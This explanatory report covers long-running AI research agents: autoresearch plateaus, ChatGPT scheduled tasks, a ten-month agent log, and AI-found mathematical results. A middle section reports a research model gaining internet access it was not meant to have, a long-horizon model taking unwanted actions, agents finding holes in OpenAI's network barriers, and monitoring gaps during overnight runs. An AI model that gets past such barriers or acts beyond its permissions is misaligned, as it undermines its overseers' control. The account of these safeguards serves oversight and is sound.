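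Extra runs can help only if their results differ. Cai and colleagues tested when this happens by giving three small models logic puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables. The runs agreed on easy puzzles, because they all succeeded, and on puzzles too hard for the models, because they all failed. Results varied most when a model's performance was about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver.

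### Ten weeks on one design

A case study from August 2026 follows a single agent on and off its plateaus. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had the agent redesign an image-recognition network over ten weeks, with about 2,400 hours of GPU time. It made one change per experiment and kept a change only if it beat the current best. The first 42 experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures:

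| Experiments | Successes | Average gain per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 4 | 5.71 percentage points |
| 7 to 13 | 5 | 0.32 points |
| 14 to 42 | 6 | 0.17 points |

Accuracy rose from 69.67% to 95.10%. The first experiment added a standard component that the starting design lacked, which raised accuracy by 21.41 points. The last 29 experiments together added about one point.

Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers, allowed it to change the code and required it to base its ideas on the literature. The share of experiments that changed the code, rather than only its settings, rose from 5% to 76%. The success rate, which had been 21% on the plateau, rose to 38%, and accuracy reached 96.59%. The same model ran the agent throughout. But they made all three changes at once, in a single run, so it isn't clear which of them mattered or whether the pattern would recur.

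The agent noticed that its progress had stalled, but it did not get past the plateau as a result. In the last phase, on a much larger set of pictures, it wrote "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" in its notes, yet its next experiment was another variation on the current design. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the keep-or-discard rule, which gave the agent no way to return to an abandoned design. However, the agent also went back to small changes after a bold idea failed, even when the rules allowed another bold attempt, so a better rule might have solved only part of the problem.

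The agent had also drawn conclusions from small experiments that did not hold in larger ones. For example, training on blended images lowered the score by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points when a larger model trained on a harder dataset. The agent started retesting such settings only after a person told it to.

### Two book recommenders at Amazon

In September 2026 a team at Amazon reported on 12 weeks of such loops in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026). One of its two systems suggests six books to a customer, and its score is how often the customer's next purchase is among them:

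| Set-up | Best score |
|---|---|
| Four weeks of tuning by engineers | 3.79% |
| One agent, changing only settings and model design | 3.73% |
| One agent, free to rewrite the whole training program | 4.17% |
| The same, plus an agent that repairs the program before it runs | 5.48% |
| The same, plus a critic | 6.90% |

Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, so a programming mistake could waste a day. On its first use, the repairing agent fixed 14 faults, one of which would have made an eight-GPU job run on a single GPU for more than ten hours.

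The critic stepped in only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. In the most important case, it wrote that the gap was "an input representation problem" and recommended describing each book by the other books that customers bought with it. Three experiments later, the score had risen from 5.48% to 5.98%.

This is good evidence that a change of direction can end a plateau, but weaker evidence for the critic itself. Each new set-up came later in the campaign, so part of its gain may be due to more experiments. The 6.90% also comes from the best of the 11 dates on which the team tested the final model. The average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' score.

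The second system sorts books into groups of similar titles. Its experiments took 6 to 52 minutes and cost about 760 times less. The engineers' version scored 0.348, and an agent working alone raised that to 0.691. A person then added more data and a new requirement about genres, which barely changed the score (0.692). Next, a person decided to group books by content alone, which lowered the score to 0.633. Finally, a person had the agent combine content with customers' behaviour, and the score rose to 0.735, the best result of the campaign.

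One human change of direction produced the record score. An earlier one had made the score worse, although the new genre requirement contributed to that. The agent's first phase accounts for almost nine-tenths of the difference between 0.348 and 0.735.

The agent in the first system also made a useful change that nobody had requested. While testing something else, it found that only about 17% of the books had enough purchase data to be candidates for recommendation. It added a way to place the others by their text, which increased coverage by a factor of 5.8. Chandran and colleagues point out that it could find this only because its instructions included statistics about the data.

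### What 1,197 experiments added

The strongest case for leaving agents alone comes from *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026). The agents ran 1,197 experiments on three training tasks without a person choosing any experiment or repairing a failed one. People had set up the search beforehand, dividing the work among five or ten specialist agents in areas such as model design and data, and giving them a shared record of every attempt.

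Across the three tasks, the agents cut the error of a size-limited language model by 0.81%, raised a small language model's test score by 38.7% and shortened the training of an image classifier by 4.59%. But most of the gains came early. The first 200 experiments on the size-limited model reduced its error by 0.73%, and another 700 added only 0.08 percentage points to that reduction. The small model's test score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2241 by experiment 25, and the remaining 175 experiments raised it only to 0.2244.

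With the number of experiments held at 200, how the agents were organised made a larger difference than the extra 700 experiments had. On the size-limited model, a single agent achieved a 0.52% reduction, and ten agents with identical instructions achieved 0.60%. Specialists without the shared record achieved 0.33% and found nothing better in their last 125 experiments.

The record also preserved attempts that a strict keep-or-discard rule would have lost. One version of the image classifier trained in 25.165 seconds but narrowly missed the required accuracy. A later experiment raised its accuracy to the required level and cut the training time to 25.146 seconds, which became the final result.

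The 38.7% gain began when an agent found that one part of the language model ran slowly on the team's GPUs. The agent replaced a mix of short and long attention windows (the stretches of text the model looks back over) with long ones only, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. Karpathy suggests the same replacement for small machines in his notes for autoresearch, so the idea was already public, although the agent may have reached it from its own measurements. Ning and colleagues say that their agents combined and transferred known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer, the design behind current language models.

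Known techniques account for much of human progress on such problems too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified 77 successive records in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Ideas taken directly from papers or software account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and new ideas for 1.6.

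AI agents shared credit for four of the records. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to recent human entries. One came from the Station, whose agents discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

### When to start again

In April 2026, METR described the returns to very large budgets on this kind of task as "essentially unknown" to the public. The later studies cover part of that range, and returns within a single line of work mostly shrink quickly. More of the same work is worthwhile while useful single changes remain untested, or when experiments take little enough compute to try combinations of changes. It can also be worthwhile when an approach needs a long uninterrupted effort, as the code-breaking challenge may have.

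After a long plateau, a few short runs from the same files can help show why progress stopped. If their scores clearly differ, the old run was probably stuck on a poor line of ideas, and the remaining budget is best spent on the best new run. If they all stop at about the same score, either there is little left to find or they share an obstacle, such as the data, the permitted edits or the evaluator. Another night of running would not have given Safdar and Saadeldin's agent access to research papers, or Karpathy's agent different training text.

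The delivery firm spent 18 dollars on three consecutive sessions and found nothing better than 9,900 km. For the same money, it could have started three agents independently from the 9,900 km program. If all three had stayed near 9,900 km, the next step would have been to change the test so that an agent could find out whether the other depot should serve those two suburbs.

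## Always-on agents in use: permissions, spending and a ten-month record

Amazon's overnight loops needed engineers to build them. On 25 September 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Pro subscribers a much simpler kind of between-session research, called Pulse. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the feature went through a user's saved memories, past chats and feedback once a night, researched what seemed relevant, and presented the results the next day as short cards. It could also read the user's Gmail and Google Calendar, but only if the user had switched this on.

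Pulse chose its own subjects, as Gwern's daydreaming loop would, but from the user's interests instead of at random. Many of the students who tried it early found it more useful once they told it what they wanted. In June 2026 OpenAI replaced Pulse with scheduled tasks, for which the user writes the instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that such features work best when users can steer them.

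According to CMOtech, OpenAI's scheduled tasks could at first check the web and connected apps at intervals but could not respond to events. OpenAI later added tasks that start when something happens, such as an email arriving. In July it released ChatGPT Work for longer jobs. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), automated tasks in OpenAI's web browser had tended to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Work could "stay with a project for hours if needed".

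### What the user settles before a run

The table compares three OpenAI products. Details of the second come from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Details of the third come mostly from *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for an agent that ChatGPT Work has since replaced.

| Setting | Pulse (retired) | Scheduled tasks | ChatGPT agent (retired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Once a night | A set time, or activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | A request or a scheduled task |
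| Data | Memories, chats and feedback; Gmail and Calendar if switched on | Connected apps, but no project files | Supported apps |
| Cap | One set of cards a day | 3 to 15 active tasks, depending on the plan | 40 or 400 requests a month on most plans |
| Approval | User switches on access to apps | May pause before sending a message or changing outside data | Paused for confirmation when needed |
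| Stopping | User turns it off | End condition, inactivity, or the user pauses it | User could interrupt it |

Most of these caps limit the number of runs rather than spending. A subscriber on the Plus plan can have five active scheduled tasks, which would add up to 120 runs a day if all five ran hourly. OpenAI limited the older agent much more tightly, to 40 requests a month for Plus subscribers. Each scheduled run counted as a request, so an hourly task would have used up the allowance in less than two days. But a cap on runs does little to limit cost when one run can last for hours. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for autonomous workplace tasks* reports that organisations on the Enterprise and Education plans can set spending limits for a group or an individual.

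The rules on data can restrict research more than the caps do. In ChatGPT, users can group files and related chats in a "project", but a scheduled task created there cannot open the files. The delivery firm could run its hourly sessions on a paid plan, but the agent could not read the firm's 400 papers if they were kept in a project.

Waiting for approval also delays work more at night. If a task needs permission at 23:00 to send a message, it may stop until the user wakes up. The user can avoid this by granting permission in advance, where the settings allow it, or by limiting overnight work to reading and drafting.

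A stopping rule is easy to write for parcel tracking, since the task can end on delivery. A research task such as "Find shorter routes" has no such end point, so a user would need to set a budget or decide how long the agent can continue without improving its results.

Companies can also build shared agents that other software starts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder can keep an agent private, share it by link within the organisation or list it in the organisation's directory. The person who reads the results may therefore not have set the agent's limits.

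Some agents rely on written instructions to limit what they do. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a file with instructions for an agent to load its long-term memory only in direct chats with its owner. Loading it in a group chat could expose personal information to strangers. An agent that mistook a group chat for a private one might still load the memory.

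### One researcher's agent over ten months

Anas Alzahrani, a physician-scientist at King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah, has published an unusually long record of such an agent in use. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) analyses his system's logs from 31 January to 2 December 2026. The agent had a persistent memory, tools, a working directory and scheduled jobs. He used it for manuscripts, teaching, research software and administration, and kept responsibility for scientific decisions and external actions.

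The logs record activity on 280 of 306 dates, or 91.5%. Scheduled jobs produced some of that activity, so Alzahrani didn't necessarily use the agent on every active date. Some of the raw logs no longer exist, so the agent may also have been active on dates with no recorded activity.

The number of files in the agent's memory folder grew from 502 in May to 1,627 in December. The count does not show how many the agent read again or how many contained errors. The server was also running low on disk space, with 5.4 of its 153.9 GiB left by December.

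From 1 May, the logs also record 694.2 million tokens. Of these, 90.5% were "cache reads" (context that the model's provider had already processed and could reuse), and only about 0.5% were output. Each recorded model call involved 150,000 tokens on average, about 800 of them output. The delivery firm's agent had a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

If the harness sends the same instruction file 1,000 times, the provider can count it 1,000 times, so a high share of re-read text does not mean that the agent made good use of its past. The token total is also uncertain because some records shared an identifier. When Alzahrani counted these records separately, the tokens recorded after 25 May doubled from 620 million to 1.24 billion, but the share of cache reads hardly changed.

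### Why the logs cannot measure the research

The logs do not record how long Alzahrani himself worked. He estimated the system's active time by adding up the gaps between events, ignoring any gap longer than 30 minutes. For a log with events at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:50, this method counts 10 minutes. It would count 40 if it included the first 30 minutes of the longer gap, and 50 if the limit were an hour.

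On the real logs, such choices raise the total from 1,679 hours to as much as 3,364. During any gap, Alzahrani might have been reading, the model might have been generating text, or a job might have been waiting in a queue. He also could not estimate the time saved, because he had no comparison period to show how long the same work took without the agent.

He measured output by searching the agent's dated notes for words such as "created", "updated" and "published". He used a second list of words, including "failed", "risk" and "verification", to find checks and problems. The word "fixed" was on both lists. A note that read "Updated the draft, but verification failed" would count as output even if nobody could use the draft.

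The output measure can show opposite trends, depending on how it is calculated. Output words appeared in 34% of the notes' sections up to 25 May and 61% afterwards, which might suggest that the agent had become more productive. But the number of such sections per active date fell from 5.0 to 3.4, which might suggest the opposite. The style of the notes had also changed, from about 14 sections per note to fewer than six.

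File counts have similar problems. Manuscript files increased from 39 to 132 and operations files from 41 to 7,348, but these totals include drafts and automatically generated files. Alzahrani documented about 1,961 dollars of spending up to 25 May, or roughly 17 dollars a day, but had no full accounts for the later months.

No independent expert judged the quality of the resulting papers or teaching materials. Alzahrani designed, used and evaluated the system himself, and he acknowledges that this can favour visible successes. He suggests that a future study list each intended piece of work before it starts, record human hours and invoices, and have an independent person decide whether to accept the result. His study is still good evidence that one person can keep such an agent running for ten months and return to the same projects.

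### Finished tasks and daily spending at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the share of delegated tasks that agents finish, which Alzahrani's logs could not measure. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how agents are speeding up OpenAI's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

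The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. In a TechRadar article on the same figures, Udinmwen (2026) reports 79% success at checking training runs but a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models.

Researchers also delegated different kinds of tasks in October than in March. To take an invented example, suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what to delegate and the easy share rises to 72%, the success rate rises to 46%, even though the agents have not improved. In reality, better models and better choices of task may both have contributed.

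In October the median researcher's daily agent use was worth 2,400 dollars at list prices, enough to pay for 400 of the delivery firm's six-dollar sessions. Udinmwen puts the figure for the heaviest users at up to 23,000 dollars. Agents ran for a combined average of 46 hours per researcher per day, with several running at once.

This spending paid for a great deal of activity, but researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". When they discussed the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. By these accounts, which come from interviews and not from a test of originality, agents had begun to contribute ideas as well as labour.

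OpenAI, like Alzahrani, was assessing its own system. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) had objected to such self-assessment in September, when the company announced that it had met a research goal it had set, defined and measured itself.

Checking the results also takes work. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. If agents produce results faster than people and proof checkers can review them, the pace of review limits how much of the research anyone can use.

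### Pauses and a stored copy of the web

OpenAI also sets limits on models that it has not yet released. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access.

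Small risks per action can add up to a large risk when an agent keeps running. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unwanted, the chance of at least one unwanted action is about 0.1% in a run of ten actions and 63% in a run of 10,000. A test made up of short runs would probably miss the problem.

On 20 September, a research model gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended it to have. The company paused work on its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter condition for continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's most advanced models. It said such runs should require structured safety documentation.

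OpenAI announced a new network rule on 23 October. The Taiwanese news report *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026) explains that its frontier models now do all their reinforcement learning with stored web pages, so they can practise searching and using websites without reaching the live internet. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure.

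OpenAI uses several layers of software barriers instead of physical separation, because staff still need outside connections to run and monitor experiments. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had its own agents test the barriers, and the agents found holes. Staff then checked the repairs.

OpenAI also changed how it stops a run. In September, a training job kept running for about two and a half hours after an alert led staff to investigate. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

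A fast stop is useful only if a person or program notices the problem in time. METR examined the monitoring that OpenAI had used up to July and found that some checks began only after an agent returned control to the user. That may be quick enough in a chat, but an agent that works all night might not return control until morning. METR did not evaluate OpenAI's later improvements.

### What a network boundary costs and protects

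A stored copy of the web is a very large but fixed corpus. An agent confined to it can still prove theorems, write programs, run simulations and, as Swanson did, connect old papers. But it cannot read a result published after the copy was made, query a live database, ask an author a question or order a laboratory test.

People can add pages later, but that takes time. Suppose the delivery firm's agent finds a reference to a useful paper outside its folder, and an employee fetches the paper the next morning. If that paper cites another, and so on through five papers, the agent needs five nights to follow references that it could have followed online in minutes.

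In return, the boundary protects outside people and systems from an agent's mistakes and makes it harder for private data to leave. It also protects the agent from new web pages written to mislead it, although a stored page can contain hostile instructions too. If every run sees the same pages, researchers can compare runs fairly. They also have a list of what the agent could have looked up when it presents an idea as its own.

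The firm could allow partial access by letting one program fetch papers from a list of approved publishers and save them to the folder, while the agent that edits the route planner stays offline. The agent could request papers during the night, and the program could refuse anything outside the list. This would remove most of the five-night delay, but the firm would have to secure the fetching program, because even a request for a paper sends some information out. The agent would also be unable to get useful methods from sites that nobody had thought to include.

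## Épi: new mathematical results from an agent that works across sessions

Mathematics suits an agent limited to stored pages, because a program can check many of the results without new data. Huang and colleagues built Épi, whose acceptance rule the delivery firm borrowed, for this kind of work. In October 2026 they reported that Épi had set 120 mathematical records in a few days using two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

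### How a campaign runs

People start a campaign by giving Épi a question, source material, a budget and an evaluator, which Huang and colleagues call a "ruler". The ruler specifies what the agent must submit, what makes a submission valid, how to measure it and which earlier value it has to beat. For a packing problem, the agent submits the position and angle of every shape. Before the search starts, the researchers check that the ruler gives the earlier solution its published score. Otherwise they might be comparing two different quantities.

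As in the invented night, to be accepted a candidate must be valid and its gain, *b* − *f*(*x*), must be at least the floor *δ*. (When a larger value is better, the gain is *f*(*x*) − *b*.) The floor stops the agent from claiming a record for a rounding difference or for routine tidying of someone else's solution.

At the end of a session, the agent writes a handover note with the current state and next steps. Experiments can keep running between sessions. A long-term memory stores lessons and "dead ends", which are approaches the agent gave up and why. The next session receives the relevant records and can open the original code and results instead of relying only on summaries.

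Épi also keeps several branches, each with separate code, tests and notes. The agent might move the shapes in a packing slightly on one branch and change which shapes touch on another. It can leave an idea basin by returning to any saved version and continuing differently. A different model reviews the history of scores, the approaches tried and the resources used, and judges whether the agent has assessed its progress correctly. This reviewer comments on the research direction, and the ruler checks each result.

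Huang and colleagues do not report how the mathematical results change without the memory, the branches or the reviewer, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. They compared a cheaper version, Épi-turbo, with OpenAI's Codex on 30 tasks that involved writing optimisation programs, using the same model for both. Épi-turbo scored 53.96 against 51.21, at an average cost of $7.30 per task against $11.35. But Codex found the better solution on 61 of the 119 comparable test cases and Épi-turbo on only 18, with 40 ties. Épi-turbo scored higher overall mainly because its programs ran faster. The comparison provides little evidence about the parts of Épi designed for long campaigns, because Épi-turbo stayed in one continuous session where possible and had the reviewer switched off, as review wasn't worthwhile on short tasks.

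### What the 120 records consist of

One hundred of the records are constructions, meaning explicit objects that beat the best known ones. Of these, 97 are geometric packings, and several campaigns began from published constructions. The other 20 records are tighter bounds on numbers that mathematicians cannot yet calculate exactly. These examples show the range:

| Problem | Earlier value | Épi's value |
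|---|---|---|
| Triangle around 34 pentagons, side length | 12.98141 | 12.97564 |
| Delivery routes for 1,047 customers, total length | 380,107 | 380,092 |
| Growth rate of shapes made of joined squares, upper bound | 4.52380 | 4.29569 |
| Constant for placing non-attacking queens, width of interval | 0.00000033 | 0.0000000039 |
| Cost of a water network, lower bound | 655.544 | 662.807 |

The gain on delivery routes is 0.004%, which would have been far below the delivery firm's minimum of 0.5%. Counting records treats all gains alike, although their value depends on the problem. Huang and colleagues also do not report how many problems Épi failed on, so the 120 records do not provide a success rate.

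In the water-network problem, engineers already had a network costing about 662.807, but the best proved lower bound was 655.544. Épi proved that no network can cost less than 662.80702839, so the known one is within about 0.00001 of the best possible. A lower bound like this can show that an agent has stopped improving because its result is already close to the best possible. For example, a proof that no valid plan is shorter than 9,890 km would have shown the delivery firm that its agent had little left to find after reaching 9,900 km.

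### Thirty-four pentagons in a triangle

The pentagon task is to fit 34 regular pentagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible equilateral triangle without overlaps. Épi started from an arrangement in an online collection kept by Erich Friedman. Each pentagon has two coordinates and an angle, so the agent had 102 numbers to adjust. It changed positions and angles together and checked every new arrangement for overlaps.

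The side of the triangle shrank by 0.0445%, from 12.9814 to 12.9756. The pentagons now cover 80.24% of the triangle instead of 80.16%. Anyone can confirm the improvement from the coordinates. The coordinates do not show that the arrangement is the best possible, nor do they give a general rule for packing 35 pentagons.

### A method that cannot reach the right answer

Épi's result on sphere packing is a different kind of discovery. Sphere packing is the problem of how densely equal spheres can fill a space. In ten dimensions, a point has ten coordinates, and a sphere is still the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre. The greatest possible density in dimensions 10 and 11 is unknown.

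In the Cohn–Elkies method, each function that meets certain conditions gives an upper bound on packing density. In dimensions 8 and 24, the lowest of these bounds equals the maximum density, so the method is "sharp" there. Huang and colleagues asked whether it could also be sharp in other dimensions.

The proof that it is not sharp in dimension *d* rests on a chain of four quantities:

*ρ*_*d* ≤ *U*_*d* < *L*_*d* ≤ *C*_*d*

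Here *ρ*_*d* is the true best density, and *C*_*d* is the lowest ceiling the Cohn–Elkies method can give. Neither is known exactly, but they can still be compared. In 2022, Cohn, de Laat and Salmon used another method to prove that the density is at most *U*_*d*. If someone can also prove that the Cohn–Elkies ceiling is at least *L*_*d*, and *L*_*d* is larger than *U*_*d*, then the ceiling must be above the true density.

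Proving *L*_*d* means ruling out infinitely many functions, but this can be done without checking them one by one. For example, suppose *x* and *y* must satisfy *x* + 2*y* ≥ 4 and 2*x* + *y* ≥ 5, and the aim is to make *x* + *y* as small as possible. Adding the two conditions gives 3*x* + 3*y* ≥ 9, so *x* + *y* can never be less than 3. Instead of trying every pair of numbers, it is enough to find the right weights for combining the conditions (here, equal weights), and anyone can check the addition.

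Rupert Li had shown in 2022 how to get such bounds for the Cohn–Elkies method by reducing the infinite problem to a finite one. Épi searched for the weights, a list of numbers called a dual vector, and obtained much higher values of *L*_*d*:

| Dimension | Earlier *L*_*d* | Épi's *L*_*d* | Known *U*_*d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04167 | 0.05643 | 0.05624 |
| 11 | 0.04167 | 0.05773 | 0.05665 |

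The figures are "centre densities", a standard scaling of density. The earlier values of *L*_*d* were below *U*_*d* and left the question open. Épi's values exceed *U*_*d* by 0.35% in dimension 10 and 1.92% in dimension 11, so even a perfect choice of function would give the wrong density in both dimensions. Épi also raised *L*_*d* in dimensions 9 and 13, but Huang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion there.

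### How far the results go beyond their inputs

Both results follow from existing definitions, but nobody had worked them out. In Boden's terms, the pentagon packing is exploratory, because Épi searched a known space of arrangements from a published starting point and found a slightly better one.

The sphere-packing result combines Li's reduction with the 2022 upper bounds, much as Swanson linked two literatures. But combining the two papers was not enough, because the earlier lower bounds were too weak. The proof also needed a dual vector good enough to close the gap, which Épi found with the plan of the proof largely in place. The result is still more useful to mathematicians than a record number, because it shows that finding the exact density in these dimensions requires extra constraints or another method. The finding that the Cohn–Elkies method is not sharp in dimension 10 is also permanent,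 while a later record could replace the pentagon packing.

Épi also proved a new case of Tuza's conjecture, which Huang and colleagues count separately from the 120 records. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by edges, if at most *k* triangles can be chosen so that no two share an edge, then deleting 2*k* edges is enough to destroy every triangle. Zijian Zeng had proved this in 2026 for networks with a core of eight points, all joined to one another, and outside points that attach to the core in at most two different ways. Épi extended the proof to three ways.

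There are 872 possible patterns with three ways of attaching. Existing theorems covered 312 of them, and Épi produced certificates for the other 560. Any number of outside points can attach in the same way, so the full claim covers infinitely many networks. Zeng had already shown that checking up to 28 points of each kind is enough, so Épi could prove the full claim with a finite calculation. The result took more than improving a score, though the agent again built on a recent human argument.

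### What people decided

People chose each question and its source material and set the budgets. They also wrote the rulers and fixed the tolerances and minimum gains before the search began. Within those limits, the agent could consult the literature and choose its own methods and experiments. The agent had to construct any certificate a proof needed.

Huang and colleagues also made the changes between campaigns, when they defined the next one. A verified record could become the next campaign's reference value, and a numerical estimate could lead to a new task of proving how accurate it was. The second kind of change requires a different way of judging results, because a proved bound needs different evidence from a good estimate. Épi's findings could prompt a new question, but the agent could not switch to it by itself partway through a campaign, just as the delivery firm's agent could not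 test its idea about the second depot.

### An operator without an invariant subspace

In December 2026 Anthropic published a result on a far better-known question. A linear operator moves the points of a space in a way that preserves addition and scaling. When a globe turns about its axis, for example, points on the axis stay on it, and points in the equatorial plane stay in that plane. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation.

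The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles, and a bounded operator stretches vectors by no more than some fixed factor. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace on Banach spaces, which are more general, but the Hilbert-space question stayed open.

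An internal research version of Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how the model built an operator as the limit of operators on larger and larger finite spaces. The proof then assumes that this operator has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction. Claude found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and helped improve the writing of the five-page paper.

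Part of the idea came from a construction in a result OpenAI published in October, which Claude read on 5 November while working on the problem. The result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which must be invariant under every operator that commutes with the given one. (Two operators commute if applying them in either order has the same effect.) An operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant ones, so OpenAI had solved a more modest problem. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a paper that sorts the October results into new and reused parts, classes OpenAI's construction as new and notes that it does not address the problem of ordinary invariant subspaces.

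Antipov (2026) explains in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that Claude borrowed the general idea of assembling an operator from blocks but found another way for the blocks to interact. Claude coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations, whereas OpenAI's construction separates the blocks with projections that commute with the operator. The change was essential because an operator that commutes with such projections can never be a counterexample to the older problem. If a projection *P* commutes with an operator *T*, then *T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*) for every vector *x*, so *T* maps the range of *P* into itself, which makes that range an invariant subspace.

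One version of the recombination charge fails here, because Claude did not copy the finished idea for the new coupling from its inputs. But the block structure came from a recent outside source, which Claude read nine days before finding the proof. An agent whose stored copy of the web ended in September would not have had it. The dates alone don't show whether Claude would have found the proof without it.

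It is also unclear whether a person gave Claude this problem or the model chose it. The problem was already in a public library of formally stated problems, though the entry, Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem*, asks for a proof of the opposite answer. OpenAI's October release shows more clearly how a company can choose problems in bulk. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them.

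### Correct, but is it new?

Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the proof. The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and three separate checking programs accepted it.

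A computer can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to check that it is the statement people care about. Here the statement must say that the invariant subspace is closed. For any nonzero vector *x*, the finite linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*(*Tx*) and so on form a nonzero invariant subspace that is never the whole of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, so without "closed" every operator would have an invariant subspace of this kind. Go Check Yourself confirmed that the Lean statement includes the condition and refers to Hilbert spaces, not just Banach spaces. The Lean proof differs slightly from the written one. Matemáticas y sus fronteras mentions a factor of two in one estimate and a different kind of limit.

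This kind of checking can settle a direct contradiction. *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces* (Enflo, 2023) announced a proof that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace. Claude's counterexample shows that this is false, so a reader who checks it can know that Enflo's argument contains a mistake without having to find it.

Lean cannot check whether a result is new, because it does not compare proofs with earlier work. It would accept a proof copied from a textbook just as it would accept an original one. *Universal operators on Banach spaces*, a specialist paper from November 2026, still described the invariant subspace problem as open, which is good evidence that the answer was new. To find out how much of the method was new, people had to compare it with OpenAI's construction.

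Most results are less famous, and establishing their novelty takes a search. Anthropic reports that in earlier work on number theory, Claude's helper agents downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already made Claude's finding. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined how it related to previous work, while Claude and another employee prepared the Lean version. Lean can definitively confirm that a proof is correct, but the finding's novelty is less certain because a literature search can miss an earlier result.

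Publication on Hexagon, a repository for mathematical work, does not show that the results in Anthropic's paper are correct or new either, because the moderators do not judge this. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results OpenAI released in October had complete Lean proofs. A fully proved result can still fail to credit the person who had the idea first, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better citations in future releases.

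Épi's acceptance rule contains the same division. A program can calculate *f*(*x*), the size of the triangle around the pentagons, from the coordinates alone, but somebody has to look up *b*, the best earlier size. Huang and colleagues used the literature and online registries available on 16 September 2026. If a smaller triangle was already on a web page they did not consult, Épi's packing is still valid but did not set a record.

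## Tests of whether an AI's idea is new

A proposed research method is harder to check for novelty than a packing record such as Épi's, because an earlier paper may describe the same method in different words. Researchers can search the literature for a match, or control which texts the system has been given and see whether it still produces the idea.

### Experts told to look for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (February 2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the originals. Of the 50 documents, 36 were proposals newly generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on language technology topics that the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that two earlier teams had published to demonstrate their systems.

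The experts scored each document from 1 to 5 for its similarity to earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi counted a 4 or 5 as plagiarism and asked the supposed source's authors to confirm it.

| Score | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step for step | 9 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 |
| 3 | Some similarity, but no exact match | 16 |
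| 2 | Very slight similarity | 14 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 |

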